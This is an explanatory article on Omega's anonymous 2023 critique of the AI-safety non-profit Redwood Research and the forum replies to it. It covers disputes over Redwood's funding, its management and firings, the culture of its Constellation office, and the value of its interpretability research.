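# Replies to Omega's 2023 critique of Redwood Research

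## What Omega claimed about Redwood Research, and who replied

Redwood Research is a non-profit that does technical research on AI safety, looking for ways to keep advanced AI systems from acting against their makers' intentions. On 31 March 2023, an anonymous account called Omega published a long critique of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Omega thought Redwood had produced too little for the money it had received and had treated some of its staff badly. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied in the comments. He shared many of the concerns and said Redwood's most important error so far was growing too quickly, but he disputed parts of what Omega had written about the research.

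The thread ran to about 90 comments. As a result, Omega corrected several statements, mostly about funding, one failed research project and the office Redwood ran. Omega's most serious allegations, which came from private conversations, concerned how Redwood dismissed people. A few people who had worked there added their own stories, but outsiders could not check Omega's cases because they stayed anonymous.

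### Redwood, its main funder and its office

Thomas and Buck Shlegeris, the chief technology officer, led Redwood in March 2023. The organisation started in 2021 and recruited almost entirely from the EA movement. It took much of its approach from Paul Christiano, who had proposed one of its first projects. Christiano was then running the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another safety organisation. At the time of writing, Omega counted ten researchers at Redwood, including people on work trials, down from a peak of 15. Omega also counted about ten departures through layoffs and other causes.

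Redwood's early research was on adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, so that it fails less often. Much of the academic work on this uses slightly altered copies of normal inputs, such as a photograph with changes a person would barely notice. Redwood attempted the harder task of training a language model never to produce text in which somebody got hurt, whatever the prompt. It therefore had to deal with unrestricted adversarial examples, which are inputs of any kind that make a model fail.

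Much of Redwood's later published work was in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Redwood developed a method called causal scrubbing to test such explanations. Suppose a researcher thinks one part of a network detects only whether a sentence is a question. The researcher can give the network a question and replace that part's output with its output for a different question. The network should behave as before, and if it doesn't, the explanation has left something out. As Omega understood it, Redwood was by then moving away from much of its interpretability work too.

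Redwood had also trained newcomers through MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp it had run twice, and REMIX, a short interpretability research programme with 30 to 50 mostly junior participants.

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker in the EA movement now called Coefficient Giving, provided $20 million of Redwood's roughly $21 million in funding. About a third of Redwood's funding went to Constellation, a shared office of roughly 30,000 square feet in Berkeley, California, which Redwood ran for AI safety and EA organisations. Staff of Open Philanthropy, ARC, OpenAI and others worked there, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood to use the space. Newcomers to the field could meet possible employers and funders in the same building. Omega therefore called Redwood a gatekeeper and thought its conduct mattered more than that of most EA organisations.

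### How Omega prepared the critique

Omega is several people. In early versions of the critique, they described the authors as two technical AI safety researchers, one senior (more than four years' experience) and one junior, along with others who had spent a lot of time in the Bay Area community. In an introduction to the whole series of critiques, published on 18 July 2023, they listed the main authors as one experienced technical researcher and one non-technical person who knows the EA community, with others contributing to some posts. The two descriptions are compatible, but Omega did not say in either who wrote which part.

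Omega's authors wrote that they would have liked to sign the critique but thought it professionally unwise. Their worry is easy to understand, since much of the field's money and office space ran through the organisations they were criticising. But Omega also suggested that funders might have done better to back other labs, and because the critique is anonymous, readers cannot tell whether any of its authors worked at one. Omega partly acknowledged this, warning readers not to assume that the authors were unbiased or had nothing to gain. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a later response to the series, accepted that anonymity has its uses, such as whistleblowing, but argued that people accused of bad research or bad character should normally be able to face their accuser, and that anonymous attacks are easy to abuse.

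Omega spent at least 50 hours on the critique, which they later thought was probably an underestimate, and soon spent another ten or more on replies. Redwood saw a draft and sent feedback and corrections. The published text includes some of Redwood's objections, including its private disagreement with the claim that its leaders did not see work culture or diversity as a priority. Omega wrote that with more time they would have asked people outside Redwood to do a final review, and that this would have caught some of the weaknesses commenters later found. They planned to do so for later posts.

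### The four charges

Omega's first complaint was that Redwood had few senior machine-learning researchers. The most experienced had spent four years at OpenAI, which Omega considered equivalent to having just finished a PhD. Omega partly blamed this shortage for at least two disruptive changes of research direction. They acknowledged that Redwood's leadership understood the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) well, that only a handful of people are experienced in both alignment and machine learning, and that outside advisers partly made up for the shortage.

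Omega also criticized Redwood's communication with the wider field. According to Omega, Redwood had never written up a significant part of its research, and much of what it did release went to the Alignment Forum, which few machine-learning researchers outside the safety community read. Machine-learning conferences had accepted two of its papers. Omega acknowledged that writing for outsiders takes time and that early results may not deserve it, but they estimated that it takes up only 10–20% of a project and thought that work worth doing was usually worth publishing.

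Omega's criticism of Redwood's research output drew the most technical argument. Omega found several of Redwood's results useful but called the total "underwhelming" for the money and staff time spent. They admitted that an outsider could not easily judge this, since so little of the work was public. Some of their reviewers had seen unpublished work and thought it generally weaker than the published work, though Omega acknowledged that there might be more work they did not know about.

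Omega's last charge was about how Redwood treated people. Omega had heard of several cases in which Redwood fired people, sometimes with little warning, after a personal setback or a conflict at work had made them temporarily less productive. They also described frequent burnout, job trials that lasted months, and an atmosphere at Constellation that made some people uncomfortable, in part because so few women worked there. Omega qualified this charge at greater length than the others, writing that other EA organisations had the same problems, that Redwood had offered some people unpaid leave, that its leaders had begun to change how they let people go, and that the burnout was probably due in part to the staff's own belief that dangerous AI might arrive soon.

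Readers can check much of the first two charges against CVs and publication lists. The output charge depends on judgements about quality and about what the same money or grantmakers' time would have produced elsewhere. Readers mostly had to rely on Omega's word for the charge about culture, because the people who had talked to Omega wanted confidentiality.

### The ties between Redwood and its funder

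Omega also worried about conflicts of interest. They reported that some of Redwood's leaders and board members had current or past personal relationships with Open Philanthropy grantmakers. A co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy also sat on Redwood's board. Omega thought that weak checks on these ties "might be partly responsible" for such a young organisation receiving so much money. They did not give, or claim to have, evidence that the ties had influenced any particular grant.

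One commenter called the relationships "incredibly problematic" and asked whether they had overlapped with the funding decisions and whether the grantmakers involved could have influenced those decisions. The commenter also asked for names, which Omega had not given. Another commenter, FayLadybug, objected to the suspicion about the board seat, arguing that funders often join the board of an organisation they support and that doing so is responsible. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, observers had faulted its investors for not taking board seats.

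Omega promised to discuss the board seat in a separate comment and planned to write more about Open Philanthropy in a later post on Constellation. Thomas did not mention the ties in his main reply. He also said little there about senior hiring or publishing for the wider field, which surprised another commenter because Redwood had seen the critique in advance.

### Who replied

Many of the people who knew Redwood well enough to judge it had some connection to it, and most of them said so.

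- Thomas wrote the main reply for Redwood. He added two short comments, one on how much of the budget had gone to research and one on earlier work in adversarial training.
- Bill, who helped to run Constellation, invited people to send him feedback on the office. He put off a fuller answer until Omega's planned post about it.
- Jacob Steinhardt, an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, advised Redwood part-time. He limited himself to a few points because Omega had mentioned him by name. Omega had also used his own lab as a yardstick for Redwood's funding.
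- A commenter from ARC Evals, ARC's team for testing AI models, warned that she was "not really impartial", being socially very close to Redwood. Her team had hired three people who came through Redwood's programmes and had used Constellation while it was getting started.
- Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, was in an odd position. Omega had held up a paper of his as the equal of Redwood's best work, and he thought the comparison unfair to Redwood. Steinhardt had helped him to write that paper up, and he said that he liked Constellation a lot.
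- Nuño Sempere pointed out a missing step in Omega's argument about money. He stated no tie to Redwood and said that he lacked much of the context.
- Ajeya Cotra had recently taken over much of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking. She had praised Redwood's engineering skills when it launched. In the thread she answered a complaint from Steinhardt about academics whom Open Philanthropy had not funded, and did not defend the Redwood grants. She had become a grantmaker only in October or November 2022 (both months appear in *New roles on my team*, a later recruitment post), well after the first of those grants.
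- Former staff and contractors described how their time at Redwood had ended, one of them in very negative terms.

Other people discussed Shlegeris's abilities as a researcher at some length, but he appears in this exchange through a former contractor's account. The contractor had learned from an automated email that a short contract was over, written to several people at Redwood and heard nothing back. After talking with Shlegeris, the contractor added that it looked like a communication problem.

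The most negative staff account came from an anonymous user. Lorenzo Buonanno, a moderator, replied with a notice that the forum was starting to attach to anonymous content of this kind. He wrote that anyone can create an anonymous user account and that readers should wait for corroboration before changing their minds much. He added that he was not singling out this comment. The caution applies equally to Omega's post.

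### The text that readers see now

Omega revised the critique while people were still arguing about it, and kept a log of the edits at the end. The entries run from the morning of 31 March to 4 April 2023. On the first day, Omega clarified that their complaints about office culture concerned only Constellation, because the earlier wording had seemed to include Lightcone, another shared office. They also removed one complaint after the person who had made it explained that the incident had happened elsewhere. On 1 April they rewrote parts of the passages on Redwood's funding and on adversarial training. On 4 April they revised the passage on the atmosphere at Constellation, after a commenter called Larks objected that the original was too vague to mean anything.

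Some comments therefore quote sentences that are no longer in the critique. FayLadybug, for example, objected to a statement that Redwood had received much more money than any other non-profit lab that Open Philanthropy funded. The statement now makes an exception for a 2017 grant to OpenAI, so the objection may confuse readers of the current text. The passage that Larks criticised has also changed. Omega seems to have pasted part of their reply to Larks into the critique, which still contains a sentence thanking an unnamed "you" for pointing out the problem.

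The log is also incomplete, because the critique now opens by referring readers to the July 2023 introduction, which was written after Omega's last entry. Omega also posted the critique on LessWrong, a neighbouring forum with many readers in AI safety, but did so several weeks late and thought the delay might explain its low score there. Until then, LessWrong readers had only *Critiques of Redwood Research*, a short post that listed the four charges and pointed to Thomas's reply.

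## How Redwood was managed: the chief executive's admissions and the accounts of staff

Thomas agreed with much of Omega's criticism of how Redwood worked. He adapted his reply from notes he had made over the previous few months, so he had probably reached most of these views before Omega published its critique.

He thought Redwood was producing research too slowly, largely because its structure was wrong and its management practices were weak. He wanted more output from a more stable team that could sustain it.

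Thomas thought the most important mistake was growing too fast. Redwood hired quickly before it had worked out clearly enough what kind of research it wanted to produce, or shown that it could produce that research reliably. The growth strained leaders who had little experience of managing people, and other mistakes followed. Thomas felt bad that this had contributed to some staff having "an unexpectedly bad experience".

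Thomas called the mistake an unforced error, because Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had raised concerns with him about it several times. At the time, he reasoned that AI safety is a confusing field, and that an organisation that waits for unrealistic clarity before hiring will learn more slowly and turn away people who could have contributed. The argument has some merit, since people in a new field often find out what works by trying things, but it doesn't account for what happens to the people hired if the guess is wrong. Thomas now thinks he was wrong, and he expected a smaller staff to get better management and more chances to grow.

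The warnings count somewhat against Omega's portrayal of Open Philanthropy as too close to Redwood to judge it, since two people at the funder saw the problem and repeatedly told the chief executive. But he could evidently ignore them, and he did not say whether they warned him before or after Open Philanthropy's second $10 million grant, in 2022.

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded years later, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt gave details that fit Thomas's account. In late 2021 Redwood's leaders decided that their first research project had gone pretty well, which Shlegeris now considers a little premature. They split the research into two directions and in December ran the first MLAB, for about 40 people. A year later, during a week's break in REMIX, Shlegeris walked around the empty classroom wondering whether mechanistic interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's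 effort. Greenblatt, who had joined Redwood around the time of MLAB, remembered that the two of them had grown much more pessimistic before REMIX began. Redwood had therefore brought in dozens of junior people to work on an agenda that some of its senior people were coming to doubt.

Shlegeris also regretted how Redwood had presented itself. It was competing with the AI company Anthropic for hires and wanted to be the natural place for safety researchers to go, and he felt pressure to appear strong and competent. He wished Redwood had started with a project lasting about a month, short enough that doing it badly would not have mattered much.

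Thomas's hope for smaller teams has some support too. Two or three people finished a later Redwood paper on AI control (ways to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are trying to) in about four months. Greenblatt attributed this partly to a few people being responsible for the whole project. But the follow-up paper, which also had few people working on it for much of the time, took 16 or 17 months, and Shlegeris mainly blamed divided attention.

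### What Thomas did not answer

Thomas ended with two objections about research, concerning which of Redwood's results mattered most and how well it had known the earlier literature. He was moderately optimistic, felt substantially better about Redwood than six months before, and called it a young organisation making "an unusual bet". One reader who knew little about the field praised the reply as humble and open.

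Another commenter asked Thomas three questions about the firings that Omega had described:

- Had Redwood ever dismissed someone for a loss of productivity that came from an event in their personal life?
- Did its leave policy include support for such events?
- Did it have a clear process for dismissals, with warnings where reasonable and a chance to improve?

The commenter said that the allegation, if true, would count heavily against Redwood, but accepted that two sides can see the same dismissal differently. They also said that such failings have nothing to do with making an unusual research bet. That seems right, since an ambitious research plan can excuse a failed project but doesn't explain why someone would lose their job without warning.

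Thomas did not reply to these questions in the thread. He may have had a good reason not to answer the first, since discussing dismissals in public can easily expose the people involved. The other two were about policy, and he could have answered them without mentioning anyone. Omega gave the closest thing to an answer, having heard that Redwood was changing who managed the research team and had begun to give people two months' notice or feedback before letting them go.

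Another commenter was surprised that Thomas had also not addressed senior hiring, publishing or the conflicts of interest, and guessed that he was busy and that most people cared more about research output.

Redwood privately disputed Omega's claim that its leaders did not see culture and diversity as a priority, by which Omega meant that these things mattered to the leaders but did not feel pressing. This is the only denial on culture that the critique records. Omega's next sentence said that some of the leaders did not think rapid turnover and burnout were significant problems, and the critique records no objection to that or to the allegation about firings. Redwood may have said more in private than Omega printed, so the lack of recorded objections is only weak evidence that the allegations are true.

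### How much the individual accounts can show

Omega knew of at least four people who had left Redwood, thought about leaving or turned down work there because of the culture and the lack of diversity, mainly of gender. They had also heard of job trials at Redwood lasting up to four months, whereas trials at other EA organisations usually last weeks. Several people had found the uncertainty stressful. Omega accepted that trials are one of the more reliable ways to tell whether someone suits a job, but wanted Redwood to keep them short and support people better during them.

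The most negative account came from an anonymous user who wrote that they had joined Redwood expecting an awesome experience and had "an awful one". The user quoted Omega's passages on firings and burnout as the main reasons, mentioned trauma from the job, and still wished Redwood's leaders well. If the account is genuine, at least one former employee recognised their own experience in Omega's description. But the comment gives no dates, role or specific events, which is a good reason to heed the moderator's warning about anonymous accounts. The user may also be one of the former staff Omega had already talked to, so this may not be an additional case.

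The account of the contractor who got the automated email is easier to assess, because both the complaint and the later explanation, that it was a communication problem, are public. The contractor thought the episode was very uncharacteristic of Redwood and was optimistic about the organisation, but suggested that it communicate better about hiring, trials and firing. The account supports the claim that Redwood sometimes ended people's work badly, though the episode looks more like disorganisation than callousness. It is unrelated to the more serious claim about personal setbacks.

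Another complaint came through Omega's feedback form, from a Constellation member whom Omega described as current or former Redwood staff. He thought the spending culture was "a little over the top". He wrote that unused servers had cost more than $10,000 and that nobody had hurried to shut them down.

Elizabeth Barnes, the ARC Evals commenter who had said she was close to Redwood, gave the most favourable account. She called MLAB the best learning experience she had ever had, by a fairly wide margin. Nanda, who had also taken part, was impressed by it too but thought such programmes might distract Redwood from its main work.

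Barnes was much less positive about management. She thought Redwood's culture and management style had not been great in various ways, partly because of hard trade-offs and the normal trouble of starting an organisation, and partly because of avoidable mistakes. She believed the leaders mostly knew this and were taking steps, but she did not expect them to become excellent managers soon. She had already given them recommendations, which she thought they had mostly accepted. She recommended that Shlegeris get coaching if he went on managing people, and perhaps even if he didn't, and that staff hear concrete praise at least once a week. She also recommended that Redwood set clear expectations for job trials and set aside time for employees' development, especially that of the best ones. When Redwood let people go, she thought it should tell them that hiring is unreliable and that Redwood, like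 a PhD programme, often gives people little management and doesn't suit everyone.

Her criticisms deserve more weight than her praise because, as a friend of Redwood, she had little reason to exaggerate them. They also overlap with what Thomas admitted and what the contractor described. These three accounts are good evidence that Redwood managed people poorly, and none depends on Omega's confidential sources. But the allegation that Redwood fired people because of personal setbacks rests only on Omega's word and one anonymous comment.

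### The complaints about Constellation

The complaints about Constellation were less specific. Omega first wrote that ten or more people, five of them members of the office, had mentioned social pressure there to defer or act a certain way. Larks found this wording too vague for readers to tell whether Omega had found something bad or something ordinary. Larks argued that every organisation puts some pressure on people, such as to wipe down exercise machines after use, and that almost every employer expects staff to follow instructions.

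Omega agreed that the claim was hard to judge and tried to explain it, saying that people felt pressure to conform in lunchtime conversations, for example, and could not be as free or loose as they would have liked. Omega thought people might feel they had to behave as they imagined funders and senior leaders wanted. This is a much more specific worry than the original, since junior researchers at Constellation ate lunch near people who might later decide on their grants. But Omega thought the pressure was weaker at Open Philanthropy's own offices, so the presence of funders cannot be the whole explanation.

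When Omega revised the critique, they added the lunchtime conversations but left out the funders and senior leaders. The current text mentions pressure to defer to "these people" without saying who they are, so readers who want to understand the complaint have to find Omega's reply to Larks.

Omega published a complaint that flirting had made people uncomfortable, then withdrew it within hours because the incident had happened elsewhere. They caught the mistake only because they checked the wording with the source after publication, and they should have checked an allegation like this before publishing it.

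The critique still includes a related claim that five to ten people, two or three of them members of Constellation, felt that others saw them more as potential dates than as colleagues, both in the office and outside it. Omega acknowledged that work and private life overlap a great deal among effective altruists in the Bay Area, and that this was not Redwood's fault. Because so few of the sources were members, the claim is better evidence about the wider community than about the office.

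Barnes, by contrast, felt very comfortable at Constellation as a woman, and had never felt that she had to defer or that people there cared more about her dating potential than her ideas. She added that she is happy to hold her ground and sometimes doesn't notice things that bother others, so her experience might not be strong evidence about theirs. She was also leading a team, and people may behave differently towards a newcomer who is looking for a job. Barnes did not want Constellation to be pressured to balance its numbers of men and women. In her experience, some places do this by hiring many women for non-technical jobs, and people then assume that any woman they meet there is non-technical. Omega wanted formal and informal ways to complain and leaders who would listen, and had not asked for equal numbers.

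Bill, replying for Constellation, neither confirmed nor disputed any of this. He wrote that Constellation cared a lot about being welcoming, and gave an email address for feedback. Nanda pointed out that an anonymous form might bring in more negative feedback. Bill agreed. He said Constellation's form for members did not work well for outsiders, and he had not wanted to delay his reply to set up another.

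### Whether Redwood could easily have done better

Akash, who had also posted the short summary of the critique on LessWrong, had talked to current and former Redwood staff and to people who had considered working there. He thought Omega had identified real problems, but that naming them was easier than fixing them. Redwood's leaders could reply that they already knew about most of these problems and had a hundred others, and that the obvious remedies would harm something else they cared about. Shorter hours, for example, might reduce research output. Omega could argue that people who work ten hours less a week produce more in the long run because fewer of them burn out, but Akash thought this claim was more complicated and not obviously true. He expected the leaders to agree that people at Constellation deferred too much, but he doubted that they knew how to fix this, and thought a sign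 asking people to speak their minds would hardly be enough.

He suggested three things that seemed fairly cheap to him:

- Constellation could hire a full-time productivity coach or therapist.
- Redwood could pay an outsider to interview current and former staff and propose changes, and then work with the leaders to carry out the useful ones.
- Someone could look critically at what Redwood told people about its expectations when they applied, did a trial or started work.

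Akash thought the third might prevent some cases in which people were fired or quit and then told others not to work at Redwood. He added that such cases did happen. This is some second-hand support for Omega from a named person who did not endorse the critique's main conclusions.

Akash had recommended the coach to Thomas many months earlier. As Akash remembered it, Thomas had predicted that burnout would be a big problem for Redwood's staff and had said he would think about the idea. Akash believed that Redwood had still not hired anyone. If Akash remembered correctly, Thomas had foreseen the burnout and been warned about growth, so inexperience is a weaker excuse for both.

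Omega replied that they would have liked to include more recommendations and might do so in later posts if they had time. They had already made several, including a standard length for job trials, more mentoring, and help for people leaving Redwood to find other work. On productivity, Omega argued that even if dangerous AI is only a few years away, the field will need researchers for those years, and it loses them if they burn out in under a year. Neither side offered data. Thomas had blamed poor management for part of Redwood's low output, which supports Omega's case for better management but doesn't show whether shorter hours would have helped.

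### The argument about anonymity

*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, the post that objected to Omega's methods, demanded that Omega immediately disclose its authors' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest, and that the AI safety and effective altruism communities agree on rules for anonymous criticism. It proposed that a small panel of trusted people from different organisations could check an anonymous critic's credentials and interests without revealing who the critic was.

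This would have helped with Omega's critique, because readers could not check whether Omega stood to gain from it. But it would have been hard to set up. Many of the people with enough standing and knowledge to sit on such a panel worked at Constellation, took money from Open Philanthropy or had friends at Redwood, and an anonymous critic might not have trusted them.

The post's author was also anonymous. One commenter argued that if people felt they needed a throwaway account even to criticise Omega, then people were more afraid to speak openly than expected, and Omega had been right to stay anonymous. The author saw no inconsistency and offered to go through verification if someone set it up. The author also claimed to have discussed only known facts, whereas Omega had made serious accusations that nobody could check. That is a fair distinction. The author also argued that a critic acting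 in bad faith would behave much as Omega had, but this is weaker because an honest critic with confidential sources would too.

Omega found the hostile comments hard to deal with. After their second critique, of the AI company Conjecture, in June 2023, Omega's non-technical author wrote that commenters seemed to forget there were people behind the account and might have phrased things differently if the authors had used their names. The author also said it was difficult to recruit technical contributors for unpaid, anonymous work that was likely to attract criticism.

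### What has happened since

Thomas left the post of chief executive at Redwood not long after the exchange. Redwood's page about him gives him two years in the post, which puts the change in 2023, and describes him as chair of its board and head of Constellation. A more recent profile calls him a founder, adviser and former chief executive of Constellation, so the page is out of date on that role. Neither source connects his moves with Omega's critique. Shlegeris succeeded him at Redwood, so Barnes's advice about coaching had been for its next chief executive.

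Constellation is now a separate non-profit, with Nicole Ross as interim chief executive. It lists a head of human resources whose work includes employee relations and performance management. Omega had asked for formal ways to complain, and a role like this could provide one, though a job description can't show whether people feel free to use it.

Omega does not appear to have published the promised post about Constellation. Bill had saved his fuller answer for that post, so the complaints about the office never got a detailed public reply in the thread. By June 2023 Omega planned to write about Anthropic next, then announced a short break. A reader later wrote that they loved the series and were sorry it had stopped. Omega's LessWrong profile still says they are writing the series.

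## Whether Redwood's research was worth its funding

Omega's main argument that Redwood had produced too little for its money was a comparison, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Redwood's best paper was no more impressive than one by two independent researchers or another by two PhD students.
2. Redwood cost far more than those people did.
3. Redwood therefore received too much money.

The Redwood paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, explains how a small group of components in a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The paper by Nanda, one of the two independent researchers, analysed a network that memorises its training examples and only much later starts getting new ones right. The two students had found a way to tell from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement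 as true.

Nuño Sempere replied that Omega hadn't shown that Redwood was overfunded, because it hadn't shown how somebody could have spent the same money on better research. He thought that good safety research might depend largely on things other than money, so a funder sometimes gets excellent work cheaply from a talented student and sometimes spends $20 million for a result of similar quality. He also said that an institution can grow more easily than a collection of one-off grants. He hadn't read Redwood's research and thought it quite possible that the work wasn't worth $20 million.

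The comparison is also weak because academia is a far larger pool to pick from than Redwood, which had at most 15 researchers, or 20 with interns. Omega said they had picked the two cheaper papers from the best of academic and independent research, and thought this fair because they had picked Redwood's best work too. The low cost of the two papers also leaves out what funders spent on other students and independent researchers who produced little, and nobody can fund only the ones who will succeed.

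The second premise is better supported. Open Philanthropy gave Nanda $70,000 for independent interpretability research, 0.5% of what Redwood received for its own work, although the grant may not have paid for that paper. Nanda, one of Redwood's main defenders on this question, has thus received money from the same funder as Redwood.

Thomas answered Sempere's point about institutions by saying that Redwood expected most of its value to come from futures in which it produced more research per dollar than it had so far. That is a reasonable way to think about a young organisation, but almost any young organisation could say the same, so it doesn't help a funder decide which ones to back.

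### The corrected figures

Thomas also pointed out that $20 million was the wrong number, because about a third of Redwood's funding went to Constellation. Omega edited the critique to make this clearer and suggested using $14 million instead. Open Philanthropy had given its money in two equal grants, in 2021 and 2022, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller grantmaker, had given $1.27 million. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had promised $6.6 million that never arrived.

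FayLadybug prompted a correction about OpenAI, which was still a non-profit when Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017. The member of Omega who replied hadn't known that. The critique still calls OpenAI a poor comparison because it later took on a profit-making structure and other investors. That is a good reason not to compare Redwood's budget with OpenAI's today, but Open Philanthropy had still made a larger grant to a young non-profit before. FayLadybug also wanted to compare Redwood with Anthropic and DeepMind, which had received hundreds of millions of dollars. Omega rejected this because those companies have different goals and raise most of their money from investors outside effective altruism.

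Omega preferred to compare Redwood with non-profit and academic groups, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The critique gives these figures:

| Group | Funding | Research staff |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood, without Constellation | $14 million over about two years | 6 to 15 |
| CHAI | about $3 million a year | 24, about half of them on extreme risks from AI |
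| Steinhardt's lab | one grant of $1.1 million over three years | 10 |
| CAIS | one grant of $5 million for more than a year | not given |

The critique still puts Redwood's funding at 3.5 times CHAI's, and Omega did not think Redwood's output was 3.5 times as good. Omega seems to have corrected Redwood's two-year total from $21 million to $14 million without updating this ratio. Omega didn't show the calculation, but $21 million over two years is $10.5 million a year, which is 3.5 times CHAI's $3 million. The corrected total is $7 million a year, or about 2.3 times CHAI's funding.

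Omega also conceded that Redwood compares better by headcount, since about as many people at CHAI work on extreme risks as worked at Redwood. A group of similar size shouldn't be expected to produce several times as much. But if half of CHAI's staff work on other things, part of its budget presumably pays for that work, which makes Redwood's cost per safety researcher look higher by comparison.

Salaries explain some of the difference. According to Omega, a fairly junior research engineer at Redwood earned $150,000 to $250,000 a year, compared with $40,000 to $50,000 for an academic researcher in the Bay Area and $200,000 to $500,000 at a for-profit lab. A commenter found the academic figure absurdly low, and Omega replied that it was standard pay for a PhD student in electrical engineering and computer science. Students accept low pay partly because they get a degree, so Redwood could hardly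 have hired engineers at that salary.

Some readers compared Redwood's funding with that of organisations outside AI. One wrote that start-ups typically raise about $2 million for their first year or two and then about $10 million for another year or two, so Redwood was spending more than usual unless its $21 million had to last at least four years. Another commenter's organisation, OneDay Health, had employed 43 people, opened eight health centres and treated 50,000 patients in rural Uganda in a year for $104,000. Redwood's funding was unusual by these comparisons, but people who think AI could kill everyone will not judge a safety lab by comparing its costs with those of health centres.

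### What else the money could have bought

Sempere said Omega's argument needed another step, and Omega agreed and split the argument into two claims. The first was that Redwood could have produced research of at least the same quality and quantity for $4–8 million over two years. Omega estimated that as much as 25–30% of Redwood's spending had gone on expanding projects such as REMIX before it had a research plan it was confident in. They also thought a senior researcher costing $200,000 to $300,000 a year could have prevented some of Redwood's mistakes. Omega conceded that growing early had been easier to defend before FTX collapsed, when many people in the movement thought it had more money than good projects to fund.

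Thomas had already admitted to growing too fast, so some of the waste is undisputed. But taking 30% off $14 million leaves almost $10 million, which is still above Omega's range. The rest of the savings would have to come from better research decisions, and Omega did not estimate how much those would have saved.

Omega's second claim was that Open Philanthropy should have given Redwood less and other groups more. They named the non-profits CAIS and FAR AI, and the academic groups of David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They also thought that young organisations with only their founders' reputation should start with smaller grants and build a track record.

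Nanda doubted that money was what these groups were missing. As he understood it, Open Philanthropy had more money than it could find uses for but too little time to assess grants and too few advisers it trusted, so it would not have given these groups much more if Redwood had never existed. Assessing academics was especially slow because some interpretability research might mainly make AI more powerful, and the one time he had recommended a grant to an academic, it had taken a lot of work. He found it plausible that the last $1 million given to Redwood would have done more good divided among the other labs, but didn't think that was the realistic alternative.

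Steinhardt replied that Redwood had also taken up grantmakers' time. He guessed that it had taken much more than most grants do, because someone from Open Philanthropy sat on its board. He was glad Redwood existed and found its research promising. But he was disappointed that Open Philanthropy had not funded some academics he thought were obvious choices, which he attributed to a bias against academia.

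Ajeya Cotra then explained that Steinhardt had sent her a list of suggested academics in November and December 2022, when she was working full-time on applications from groups that had lost FTX money. That work tailed off in January, and she thought she should have contacted at least a few of the academics by about February. She now planned to talk to several in the second quarter of 2023, and had not decided against anyone on the list. But she thought she had probably been slower because she and Steinhardt disagreed about how good academic culture is at finding the truth and how much academics had contributed to alignment.

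Her account supports Nanda's point about time and, to a lesser degree, Steinhardt's about bias. It is little help in judging whether Open Philanthropy should have made the Redwood grants, because the few months it covers came after both grants. Nanda accepted that Open Philanthropy might be making many mistakes and said his main objection was to treating those mistakes as a criticism of Redwood.

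He also doesn't account for a funder's option to keep money it can't use well this year. The collapse of FTX had left many safety projects short of money by the end of 2022, so Redwood's grants could have gone to them instead, even if no other lab was ready for the money in 2021.

Nanda had written elsewhere in the thread that he couldn't see how else to spend $20 million on good interpretability research, although he didn't claim there was no way. A member of Omega called this their biggest disagreement and offered three ideas.

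- **Give more to good academics.** Nanda had praised the labs of Christopher Potts, David Bau and Martin Wattenberg, and as far as Omega knew, Open Philanthropy had funded only Bau. Nanda was already helping one of the three professors to get more money and thought it a very good use of funds. But he thought it hard for an academic lab to spend more than about $1 million productively. Some professors also didn't know how to apply, or were uncomfortable taking money from effective altruists.
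- **Hire experienced interpretability researchers and move them to more important problems.** Omega thought a fair number of people would welcome this. Nanda didn't know any and asked for introductions. He doubted that many of them would do work he considered good, even if they were willing.
- **Give about 20 early-career researchers $100,000 each for a year, with a monthly call from a mentor.** Redwood or a funder could then back the ones who did well. Nanda liked this idea, which resembled his own mentoring of junior researchers, but said that somebody would have to run it and that money was not the obstacle.

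Nanda also thought it unreasonable to expect Redwood to do any of this, since it had its own plan and was not a grantmaker. This is a good defence of Redwood but not of Open Philanthropy. The third idea would have cost $2 million, a seventh of what Redwood had for its own work, and even Nanda thought it worth trying. Omega claimed only that funders had hardly explored the three ideas, not that any of them would certainly have outperformed Redwood. Omega partly answered Sempere's objection by naming plausible alternatives, but did not show that these would have produced better research.

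### How good the research was

Thomas objected to Omega's choice of paper. Redwood considered causal scrubbing its most significant work so far, and substantially more important than *Interpretability in the Wild*. According to Nanda, that paper had not been a priority for Redwood, and three junior staff had done most of the work with advice from Steinhardt.

Causal scrubbing, Redwood's swapping test, can also check and score an explanation with several linked parts. For example, a model might read "A B" in a text, later see "A" again, and predict "B". A researcher might think that one component records which token (a word or part of a word) came before each position, and that a second uses this record to find the token that followed "A" last time. The researcher makes all the swaps this explanation allows, and the score is the share of its original performance that the model keeps.

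Nanda rated causal scrubbing about as highly as *Interpretability in the Wild*. He said causal scrubbing had influenced other safety labs, and that the paper had influenced his own research more than most work in the field. He ranked Redwood among the world's top five interpretability labs, though he admitted his bar was low. Omega thought causal scrubbing was much more novel than the paper and was aimed at an important problem, but weren't sure it would lead to a workable solution.

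Later work supports both views. One ACDC author said that causal scrubbing had inspired the tool, which automatically searches for the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on artificial examples with known correct explanations. The method identified correct explanations and could measure how wrong a bad one was, but it also passed some false ones. This can happen when the swaps make the model better on some inputs and worse on others, and the gains and losses cancel out in the average. Causal scrubbing is still useful despite this flaw, but a good score is weaker evidence than it seems.

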